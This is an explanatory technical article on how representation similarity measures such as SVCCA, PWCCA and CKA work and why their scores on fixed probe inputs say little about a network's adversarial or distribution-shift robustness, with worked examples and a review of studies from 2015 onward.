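# Limits of representation similarity measures such as CKA and SVCCA for judging network robustness

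## What do SVCCA and CKA compute, and what counts as robustness?

Representation similarity measures score how similarly two neural networks process the same inputs internally. A researcher feeds the same inputs, usually ordinary test images, to both networks, records the activity of one layer in each, and reduces the two recordings to a single number, typically between 0 and 1. The two best-known measures are singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), introduced in 2017, and centered kernel alignment (CKA), an older statistic adopted for this purpose in 2019. Researchers have used both to test whether networks with different starting weights, sizes or training data learn the same internal representations.

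A network is robust if it keeps producing correct outputs when someone perturbs its inputs, or when the inputs come from a different source than its training data. People sometimes argue that networks with a high similarity score must share their strengths and weaknesses. Whether that follows depends on what the similarity measures compute and which kind of robustness is meant. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and conclusions from it may not carry over to language models.

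### From a layer to a matrix

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, called its activation, for every input. The representation of an input at a given layer is the list of that layer's activations for the input. Stacking the representations of *n* inputs as rows gives a representation matrix with one column per neuron. These *n* inputs are called the probe inputs, and the probability distribution they are drawn from is called the input distribution. In most studies, this is the distribution of the training data.

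A similarity measure takes two representation matrices for the same probe inputs and returns one score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, describes the problem in similar terms. The matrices may differ in width, since one layer can have more neurons than the other, but row *i* must belong to the same input in both. The measures below all start by subtracting each column's mean, so a constant offset in a neuron's output does not affect the score.

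In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) represent a neuron by its responses to a finite set of training or validation inputs. They considered using its outputs on every possible input, which would describe the neuron completely, but that set is infinite, and they were more interested in how a neuron represents the features of a particular dataset, such as natural images, than in how it responds to random data. Later measures also use a finite set of inputs. Two networks with equal activations on those *n* inputs therefore get a perfect similarity score, however they respond to other inputs.

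Convolutional image networks also require a choice of what to count as a neuron. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of a picture, so its output for one picture is a block of height × width × channels. When comparing the same layer in two networks, Raghu and colleagues treated each channel as a neuron and each position in each picture as a separate data point. When comparing different layers, they flattened the block, which makes every position in every channel a neuron and produces very wide matrices. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, instead averaged each channel over all positions.

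Comparing the two matrices column by column fails because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons together with their outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Networks can also distribute the same information differently over their neurons. For example, suppose the four probe inputs are a bright cat, a dark cat, a bright dog and a dark dog. Network A has one neuron for species, with activations (2, 2, −2, −2), and one for brightness, with activations (1, −1, 1, −1). The activations of network B's two neurons are the sum and difference of A's, (3, 1, −1, −3) and (1, 3, −3, −1). Each of B's neurons has a correlation of 0.89 with A's species neuron but only 0.45, up to sign, with A's brightness neuron. A one-to-one matching therefore finds no good counterpart for brightness in B, even though subtracting B's second neuron from its first and halving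 the result recovers it exactly.

### Canonical correlation, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which goes back to Harold Hotelling's work of 1936, gets around this by comparing weighted combinations of neurons. Call such a combination a direction. For centred representation matrices *X* and *Y*, CCA looks for the direction in each whose values over the probe inputs correlate most strongly:

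$$\rho_1=\max_{w,\,v}\ \operatorname{corr}(Xw,\ Yv).$$

It then finds the next most correlated pair of directions, requiring each to be uncorrelated with the directions already found in its own matrix. Repeating this yields *p* canonical correlations, where *p* is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. Their mean is the usual CCA score. For networks A and B above, both correlations are 1.

A computer finds all the pairs at once. Write $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ for the covariance matrices of the two layers and $\Sigma_{XY}$ for the covariances between them. As Morcos and colleagues derive, the canonical correlations are the singular values of

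$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}.$$

The two outer factors rescale each layer so that every direction has the same variance. This makes directions along which the inputs spread widely indistinguishable from those along which they barely differ.

This is a drawback if the weak directions are mostly noise. Raghu and colleagues give an example with three layers. The first has 50 dimensions. The second has 200, of which 50 match the first layer perfectly and 150 are noise. The third also has 200, of which 50 match and 150 are useful but different. CCA returns identical correlations when it compares the first layer with either of the others. SVCCA is their repair, and it has three steps:

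1. Apply a singular value decomposition to each centred matrix. This splits it into perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the inputs spread along each. Keep the leading directions that together explain 99% of the variance and drop the rest.
2. Run CCA on what remains.
3. Average the canonical correlations.

The SVCCA paper describes its 99% threshold in two ways. The main text applies it to variance, while the formula in the appendix applies it to the sum of singular values, and variance is proportional to their squares. Suppose a layer has two directions with singular values 4 and 0.2. The stronger direction holds 99.75% of the variance, so the variance rule discards the weaker one. The stronger direction accounts for only 95% of the sum of singular values, so the appendix rule keeps both. Later descriptions, including that of Klabunde and colleagues, use variance.

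To support pruning, Raghu and colleagues reported that 25 well-chosen directions of a 512-neuron layer gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The photographs were unperturbed, so the result doesn't show whether the discarded directions matter when someone perturbs the input.

Morcos and colleagues thought a plain average still underrated the similarity of networks. They tracked canonical correlations between a layer during training and the same layer at the end, and saw many of them still changing well after the network's performance had settled. They took the unsettled directions to be noise that the task does not need. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction and weights it by how much of the original layer it accounts for. If $h_i=Xw_i$ is the *i*-th canonical direction of *X*, scaled to length 1,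 and $x_j$ is the column of neuron *j*, then

$$\text{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle| .$$

The weights come from *X* alone, so exchanging the two networks can change the score.

### Linear CKA

CKA takes a different route. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed to compare the inputs with one another inside each network first, and only then to compare the networks. The matrix $XX^{\mathsf T}$ is a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product of the representations of inputs *i* and *j*, which is large and positive when the two lie in the same direction from the centre and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Both networks yield a table of the same size, however many neurons they have. Linear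 CKA measures how well the two tables agree:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\mathsf T},\,YY^{\mathsf T}\rangle}{\|XX^{\mathsf T}\|_F\,\|YY^{\mathsf T}\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F}.$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries, and the subscript *F* marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The first form is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each laid out as one long vector. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) describe CKA this way in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. They also relate it to representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares tables of distances between stimuli and becomes equivalent to CKA after an extra centring step. The second form uses $Y^{\mathsf T}X$, which, up to a constant factor,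 lists the covariance of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other. The two forms always agree, so one can use whichever involves the smaller matrices.

Now compare network A with a network C that has the same two neurons but different emphasis: species moves its representation by 1 in either direction and brightness by 2. With the pictures in the order bright cat, dark cat, bright dog, dark dog, the matrices are

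$$X=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\\-2&1\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&-2\\-1&2\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

All columns sum to zero, so the matrices are already centred. For the second form of CKA we need three small products:

$$Y^{\mathsf T}X=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix},\quad X^{\mathsf T}X=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^{\mathsf T}Y=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&16\end{pmatrix}.$$

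The numerator is 8² + 8² = 128. Each norm in the denominator is √(16² + 4²) = √272, so the denominator is 272 and CKA is 128/272, or about 0.47. The tables of pairwise similarities give the same numerator. The bright cat's row is (5, 3, −3, −5) in A's table, where it is most similar to the dark cat, and (5, −3, 3, −5) in C's table, where it is most similar to the bright dog. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32 for this row, and 128 for all four rows.

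CCA gives the same pair a score of 1, because each neuron of C is a rescaled neuron of A. The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Network D keeps A's species neuron but replaces the brightness neuron with one for whether the picture was taken indoors, with activations (1, −1, −1, 1). On these four pictures, the indoor neuron is uncorrelated with both species and brightness, so the canonical correlations between A and D are 1 and 0.

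| Network compared with A | Mean CCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: same two features, mixed across neurons | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C: same two features, brightness spread wider than species | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| D: same species neuron, brightness replaced by indoors/outdoors | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

(SVCCA equals mean CCA in all three rows, since the weaker direction holds 20% of the variance and survives the pruning.)

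An identity from Kornblith and colleagues accounts for the last column. Let $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ be the perpendicular directions of *X* over the probe inputs and the amounts of variance along them, and let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for *Y*. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

CKA weights each overlap between a direction in one network and a direction in the other by the product of their variances. Networks A and D share a direction that holds 80% of the variance in each, and this direction accounts for 256 of the 272 units in the denominator. Their CKA is therefore about 0.94, only 0.06 below the maximum, even though D's representation of these pictures does not encode brightness at all.

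The dot product is one way among several to fill in the tables. A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to a pair of inputs, and CKA accepts any valid one. For tables *K* and *L*, and with *H* for the matrix that does the centring, the general formula is

$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KHKH)\,\operatorname{tr}(LHLH)}} .$$

The most common alternative to the linear kernel is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which falls towards zero as the distance between two representations grows. A small bandwidth σ makes the score depend mainly on which inputs are close neighbours, while a large σ gives long distances more influence. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, found results close to those of the linear kernel in most experiments, and used the linear kernel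 by default. Most later work also used the linear kernel, and "CKA" without further description means linear CKA.

### What the measures ignore

Any similarity measure treats some differences between two matrices as no difference at all. CCA ignores every invertible linear map of either layer, that is, any remixing and rescaling of the neurons that someone could undo. Linear CKA ignores rotations and reflections, which include reordering the neurons, and it ignores multiplying a whole layer by one constant; it does respond to stretching one direction more than another, as network C showed. SVCCA ignores the same changes as linear CKA. It also ignores a general invertible map if the pruning step happens to keep the same directions afterwards. PWCCA is the odd one out. It ignores a uniform rescaling, but its weights add up absolute values neuron by neuron, so rotating the layer that supplies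 them can alter the score. (Some later papers, among them one by Nanda and colleagues discussed below, list SVCCA as lacking invariance to rotation and uniform rescaling. The formula does not bear this out.)

Raghu and colleagues ignored every invertible linear map because the next layer of a network can usually undo it. That layer usually begins by multiplying its input, the representations *X*, by a weight matrix *W*. Replacing *X* with *XA* and *W* with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the product *XW*, and hence the network's output, unchanged, so a similarity measure should arguably return the same score before and after.

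Kornblith and colleagues raised three objections, the first of which is a theorem. If both layers have at least as many neurons as there are probe inputs, and their matrices have full rank *n*, then some invertible matrix *A* turns one into the other exactly. *A* can be constructed by adding rows to each matrix until it is square and invertible, then multiplying the inverse of the first by the second. A measure that ignores invertible linear transformations must therefore give the two layers the same score against any third layer, whatever they represent. In the example of the cats and dogs, centring leaves at most three independent directions, so any two networks with three independent neurons would have a CCA score of 1. Wide convolutional layers can have more neurons than there are training images, and then no realistic choice of probe inputs avoids the problem.

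Their second objection is that stretching a layer's input changes what the network learns, even though a later layer could undo the stretch. This happens because gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its error, makes faster progress along directions of high variance. Rotations do not have this effect when the initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, which is why Kornblith and colleagues accepted invariance to rotation. The third objection is that a measure that discards scale misses structure observed in practice. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar high-variance directions, and distances between representations have proved useful, for instance in transferring the style of one image to another.

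These are good reasons to prefer CKA for matching layers between networks, the test Kornblith and colleagues used to judge it. They are weaker reasons to use it for judging robustness, because a direction with little variance on the probe inputs adds almost nothing to CKA. The next layer can still multiply that direction by large weights, so that it determines the output. Kornblith and colleagues called similarity of representations an ill-defined problem because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a score should capture. Klabunde and colleagues likewise say that what a measure should ignore depends on the user and the purpose.

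### Two kinds of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, while a person would still put it in its original class. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) defines the term by that human judgement. The definition from the US standards agency NIST (2025) requires that the altered input stay similar to the original, for example by a distance metric, and that it change the prediction to one the attacker chose. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example of a network that labels a photograph of a panda correctly but mislabels a copy that looks the same to the eye.

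Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that examples made for one network often fool others with different numbers of layers or different training data, an early hint that separately trained networks share weaknesses. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed these errors to the largely linear behaviour of networks. For example, a single neuron might multiply each input value by a weight and add up the results. If every input value shifts by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the neuron's output rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so with ε = 0.01 and an average absolute weight of 0.1, the output rises by about 3, even though no input value changes by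 more than 0.01.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work follows:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image with correct label *y* from the data distribution $\mathcal D$, and *L* for the loss, which grows as the output gets worse. The set $\mathcal S$ contains the perturbations δ that the attacker may use, commonly those that change each pixel value by at most ε. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed perturbation, and training looks for weights that minimize this worst-case loss.

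Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting near *x*, PGD repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back into the allowed set if it falls outside. Training then updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals. A network trained with this procedure or a variant of it is called a robust network, and one trained in the ordinary way is called a standard network.

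Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under adversarial perturbations of a stated maximum size. The figure means little unless that size and how it is measured are given. In 2017 the best networks of Mądry and colleagues reached 89% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks, so a "robust" network could still misclassify more than half of the CIFAR-10 images. Such figures are upper bounds, because a stronger attack may find harmful perturbations that the earlier ones missed.

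Distribution shift occurs, without any attacker, when the inputs a network receives come from a different distribution than its training data, such as photographs from another camera, in fog, with compression artefacts, or of objects in unusual poses. A network is robust to a given shift if its accuracy holds up on average over the new distribution, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case within a small neighbourhood of each input. A network can do well at one and badly at the other, because fog changes an image far more than any allowed δ but is very unlikely to produce the precise pattern that an attacker would compute.

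### Correct outputs and unchanged representations

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, require a robust network to produce correct outputs and to keep them consistent when irrelevant details of the input change. The second requirement concerns invariance. A network is invariant to a change from *x* to *x′* if it represents both inputs the same way, or in practice nearly the same way. Which changes are irrelevant depends on the task. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when turned upside down, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9. Researchers usually use human perception to decide which changes are irrelevant.

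A network can be invariant without being correct. One that outputs "cat" for every picture is invariant to all perturbations, but it is right only one time in ten on a test set with ten equally common classes. Nanda and colleagues therefore call high invariance of the representation necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

The word "necessary" applies strictly to the network's final decision and only loosely to the layers before it. Suppose the last layer of network A uses the species neuron and gives the brightness neuron a weight of zero. Dimming the picture then changes the representation but not the answer. Robustness requires that irrelevant changes not move an inner layer's representation far along the directions that the rest of the network uses. The representation matrix alone contains no information about which directions those are.

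## What did similarity studies conclude about networks trained in different ways?

From 2015 on, researchers compared networks that differed in their starting weights, size, training data or architecture (the kinds of layers and how they connect). Anyone arguing that similar networks share weaknesses has to start from results like these, although the studies were not about robustness.

### Early results on starting weights and training

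Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracy on the validation set, images kept out of training, was between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each neuron in one network, the researchers looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with it across the validation set.

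Many neurons had a nearly perfect counterpart, but many others had none. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of the neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

A neuron without a partner may still be a mixture of several neurons in the other network, as with networks A and B above. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. On average, predicting one neuron took about five neurons in the first layer and two or three in the second. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers did not fully understand why. They concluded that training produces some features reliably and others only sometimes, and that different networks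 can share small groups of directions without sharing individual neurons.

In 2017, Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to follow networks through training. They worked mostly with CIFAR-10 and compared every layer at successive moments with every layer of the finished network. They studied a plain convolutional network and a residual network (ResNet), which has skip connections that add a layer's input to its output. In both, the layers close to the input reached their final representations first and later layers followed, apart from the very last ones. This suggested that training could save computation by no longer updating the lower layers, one after another, while the upper layers continue to train. Doing so also appeared to improve accuracy on new images.

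Trained networks that started from different weights had similar first and last layers but less similar middle layers, as Li and colleagues also found. The plain network and the ResNet were noticeably similar in their lower layers and became less similar in higher layers.

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to test whether networks that learn a general rule resemble one another more than networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and another five on the same images with randomly shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for all five. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so the second group could only memorise them. The early layers were equally similar in both groups. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were clearly more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to the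 networks trained on true labels.

How similar the networks were in the last layer, which outputs class probabilities, depended on which CIFAR-10 images the researchers used to compare them. On training images, the outputs were nearly identical within each group because every network had learned its labels almost perfectly. On test images, the networks trained with true labels still agreed, but the memorising networks clearly differed from one another.

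Morcos and colleagues also varied the width of their networks, from a quarter of the standard number of neurons per layer to seven times that number. Wider networks with different starting weights were more alike. The PWCCA distance between them, which is one minus the PWCCA score, fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 as width increased. Before training, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect came from training. Distance and test accuracy had a correlation of −0.96, and the researchers suggested that similarity on training images might predict accuracy on new ones. But distance and accuracy both changed with width, so this correlation doesn't show that similarity would predict accuracy among networks of equal width.

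In a third experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same architecture with various learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Grouping the networks by PWCCA distance gave five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates. Earlier work had found almost the same clusters by measuring how well networks keep their accuracy as their filters are deleted one after another. A similarity score on ordinary images can therefore track one kind of robustness, how well a network copes with internal damage. The experiment did not measure robustness to perturbed or shifted inputs, which is a different property.

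### Do different starting weights lead to different representations?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, reached a more sceptical conclusion than earlier work. They trained groups of five networks that differed only in their starting weights, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and recorded activations on the validation images. To compare the same layer in two networks, their algorithm starts with all the neurons of both. It discards any neuron that cannot be reproduced, to within a relative error ε, as a weighted sum of the other network's remaining neurons. It repeats this until there are none left to discard, and the score is the share of neurons that remain. For networks A and D above, the algorithm discards the brightness neuron and the indoor neuron and keeps the two species neurons, so the score is 0.5.

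For most convolutional layers the score was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. It was higher near the input and sometimes near the output, but Wang and colleagues did not take these higher scores as a sign that the networks had learned the same things. Two accurate networks must produce similar outputs, so the layers just before the output must be similar too. Layers near the input process the same images with small filters, which leaves little room for differences. Even in these layers, matches between single neurons or small groups were rare.

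The researchers left open whether the networks had learned different representations or whether their measure was the wrong one. The measure is strict. Suppose the best weighted sum misses a neuron's centred activations by 30% of their length. The sum then accounts for 91% of the neuron's variance, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, but the neuron still fails a tolerance of ε = 0.25, and a layer made up entirely of such neurons would score zero.

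Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures on pairs of networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, a measure should identify the layer in the same position in the other network as the most similar. They ran this test on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, leaving out the output layer. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

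| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA (mean correlation) | 9.9% |
| CCA (mean correlation) | 1.4% |

Averaging squared correlations instead raised SVCCA's score to 15.1%, and no other pruning threshold revealed the order of the layers. Linear CKA recovered that order almost without error. The earlier impression that intermediate layers of separately trained networks have little in common therefore needed revising. The older results remain valid because they measure something different. Wang and colleagues gave every neuron the same weight, however little it varied, whereas CKA depends mostly on the few directions along which the images spread most, so two networks can agree on those directions and differ in nearly everything else.

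The advantage of CKA was also smaller outside image classification. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test with ten transformer networks that translated English into German. All the measures now did much better than chance. At three of the four points where the researchers recorded activations within each layer, PWCCA found the corresponding layer more often than linear CKA did.

### Depth, width and training data

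After CKA passed their test, Kornblith and colleagues used it to compare networks that differed in more than their starting weights. When they made a network deeper, the new layers seemed to fit between the old ones, and layers at corresponding depths still resembled each other. As they made layers wider, CKA between networks with different starting weights approached 1, first in the early layers and then in the later ones. This supported what Morcos and colleagues had found with PWCCA.

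Deepening a network by repeating each layer twice raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but repeating each layer eight times lowered it to 91.3%. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last one. To check whether these layers were still useful, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer. The classifiers' accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

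Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes, were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones. Untrained networks scored much lower, so the similarity did not come from the architecture alone.

For *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith trained ResNets with up to 224 layers or up to ten times the standard width, and computed CKA between all pairs of layers within each network. In the large networks, a long run of consecutive layers had almost the same representation. These layers form a bright square on a chart of the scores, and the researchers called this pattern the block structure. Whether it appeared depended on the size of the network relative to its training data. When they trained on fewer images, narrower networks developed it too.

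The formula for CKA shows where the square comes from. In these layers, a single direction held most of the variance. When that is true of two layers, CKA comes close to

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)\approx\langle u_1,v_1\rangle^2,$$

where $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the leading directions of the two layers. The leading direction passed through the whole block almost unchanged, so the scores within the block were close to 1. Removing it from the representations made the block nearly disappear. The layers in the block also contributed little to the result. Linear classifiers trained on them hardly improved from one layer to the next, and deleting some of them barely changed the network's accuracy.

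The researchers then compared large networks with different starting weights. Layers outside the block were fairly similar across networks, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar because each network had its own leading direction. The earlier finding that wider networks become more alike therefore held for the networks that Morcos, Kornblith and their colleagues had tested, but it fails for a large part of a ResNet that is very wide for its training data. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) later changed the interpretation of the block structure by tracing it to a small group of test images with unusually large activations. The structure vanished when the researchers left those images out.

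### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In 2020, most image classifiers were convolutional. A vision transformer instead cuts an image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others, even in the first layer. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) used CKA to compare several vision transformers with convolutional ResNets. They trained most of these models on JFT-300M, a very large image dataset.

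Lower and higher layers were much more similar to each other in a vision transformer than in a ResNet, where the layers fell into distinct stages. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The last third of the transformer's layers had no close counterpart in the ResNet.

Two further experiments help explain these scores. A transformer layer has several attention heads, each of which selects the patches it draws on. The researchers compared subsets of the heads in the first layer with the lower layers of a ResNet. CKA was highest for heads that drew mostly on nearby patches, and it fell steadily as heads drew on more distant ones. The researchers also trained transformers with the skip connections removed from one part of the network. The layers before this gap then had very little similarity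 to those after it, and performance dropped by 4% when the gap was in the middle of the network. In both experiments, CKA changed as expected with a known difference between the networks.

### Which inputs did the studies use?

The table lists what differed between the networks and which inputs the researchers used to compare them.

| Study | What differed | Probe inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2015 | Starting weights | ImageNet validation images |
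| Raghu and colleagues, 2017 | Moment in training, starting weights, architecture | Training or validation images, mostly CIFAR-10 |
| Morcos and colleagues, 2018 | True or shuffled labels, width, learning rate | Mostly CIFAR-10 training images, with some test images |
| Wang and colleagues, 2018 | Starting weights | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet validation images |
| Kornblith and colleagues, 2019 | Starting weights, depth, width, training data | CIFAR-10 training and test images, CIFAR-100 test images, news sentences |
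| Nguyen and colleagues, 2020 | Width, depth, starting weights, amount of training data | Test images from the training dataset |
| Raghu and colleagues, 2021 | Convolutional network or transformer, skip connections | Images from classification benchmarks |

Nearly all the probe inputs were images the networks had trained on or held-out images from the same dataset. Some agreement in the scores was inevitable because networks that classify the probe images correctly must agree on them near the output, as Wang and colleagues pointed out. This agreement does not show whether the networks also agree on images they misclassify.

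The comparison of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks is a partial exception. Kornblith and colleagues ran it on the test images of each dataset in turn, so half of the networks were always given images from a dataset they had not trained on. The early layers were similar both times. This is some evidence that the similarity of early layers extends beyond the training distribution, but the change is mild, since both datasets consist of small, clean colour photographs. In their 2022 paper, Nguyen and colleagues also reported that the block structure appears when networks trained on CIFAR-10 are given images from outside that distribution, but this result concerns layers within one network, not the similarity of two networks. None of these comparisons used adversarial examples.

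### Corresponding layers and interchangeable networks

Similarity studies reached the fairly modest conclusions that corresponding layers can be found in different networks, that early layers tend to converge, and that later layers depend more on the task and on chance. The studies also contain several reasons not to conclude from a score near 1 that two networks are interchangeable and share every property, including robustness.

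The 99.3% figure measures how often a layer was more similar to the corresponding layer of another network than to any of that network's other layers. If the fifth layer of one network scores 0.6 with the fifth layer of another and at most 0.5 with every other layer, the test counts this as a success, although 0.6 is far from a perfect match. Even a high score can reflect similarity in only a small part of the representation. Kornblith and colleagues found that two CIFAR-10 networks with different starting weights shared mainly the directions with the most variance. The last layer before the output had 64 neurons but only about ten shared directions, as many as there are classes.

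Networks with the same overall accuracy can also make different mistakes on ordinary images. Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 deep, narrow ResNets and 100 shallower ones twice as wide on CIFAR-10. The two groups' average accuracy was statistically indistinguishable, but they tended to fail on different test images, with differences much larger than chance would produce. On ImageNet, deep and wide networks differed significantly in accuracy on 419 of the 1,000 classes. The gaps were small. Wide networks correctly classified 74.9% of buildings, other structures and geological formations, compared with 74.6% for deep networks, while deep networks led by 72.4% to 72.1% on consumer goods. The test images were unperturbed and came from the same dataset as the training data, where one would expect networks with similar representations to agree most.

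## Why does a score on a fixed set of inputs say little about robustness?

Robustness concerns inputs that a network has yet to receive, whereas a similarity score uses only the probe inputs. Nanda and colleagues concluded from this mismatch that existing similarity measures offer "no insight" into the robustness of the representations they compare. Their conclusion is nearly right about what a score implies, but it is harder to defend as a claim about the networks that people actually train.

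### Three objections to the measures

Nanda and colleagues gave three reasons. One is that CKA and similar measures compare how two networks represent the same pictures, whereas invariance depends on how similarly one network represents two different pictures, such as the same street in clear weather and in fog.

Nanda and colleagues also object that similarity measures rely only on observational data. The measures are computed from recorded representations without running the networks again, whereas invariance concerns what happens when someone intervenes to change the input. They cite a central result of research on causality, that observational data alone do not determine the effects of interventions. In the slides for their talk, they concluded that a test of invariance has to explore points outside the probe inputs.

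Their remaining reason is that sharing an invariance has a direction. The network that outputs "cat" for every picture shares all the invariances of any other network, but a network that tells pictures apart does not share all of its invariances in return. A symmetric score gives one number for both directions. (CKA is not even defined for a constant network, because centring turns its representation matrix into zeros and the formula then divides by zero.)

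### Changing a network but not its score

A short proof makes the point about observation exact. Let *f* and *g* be the functions that two networks compute up to the layers under comparison, and let *X* be the *n* probe inputs. A similarity measure *S*, whatever its formula, returns

$$S\big(f(X),\,g(X)\big).$$

If we replace *g* with a function *g′* that agrees with *g* on the *n* probe inputs but differs elsewhere, then *g′(X)* = *g(X)* and the score stays the same.

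The change can take a network from full robustness to none. Suppose *f* classifies every probe input correctly and keeps doing so under all allowed perturbations. For each probe input $x_i$, pick a point $z_i$ that an attacker may reach from it and that is not itself a probe input. Then add a narrow spike to the representation at each of these points:

$$g(x)=f(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{\|x-z_i\|}{\rho}\Big)\,b_i .$$

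We choose the width ρ small enough that no spike reaches a probe input or another spike, and we choose $b_i$ so that $g(z_i)$ equals the representation of a probe input from a different class. The second network has the same final layers, so it misclassifies every $z_i$. The two representation matrices are identical on the probe inputs, so CKA and SVCCA are exactly 1, but robust accuracy on those inputs is 100% for *f* and 0% for *g*.

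This construction assumes that a fully robust *f* is possible, which would fail if images of different classes lay very close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, any two training images of different classes differ by at least 0.212 in at least one pixel value. Attacks in robustness experiments usually change each value by at most 0.031. The neighbourhoods that an attacker can reach from images of different classes therefore do not overlap, and a classifier that picks the class of the nearest image is correct throughout all of them. The gaps between the images make both the robust function and the one with spikes possible.

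Adding more probe inputs from the same distribution hardly helps, because the spikes fill a negligible share of the 3,072-dimensional input space and a new test image will almost never land in one.

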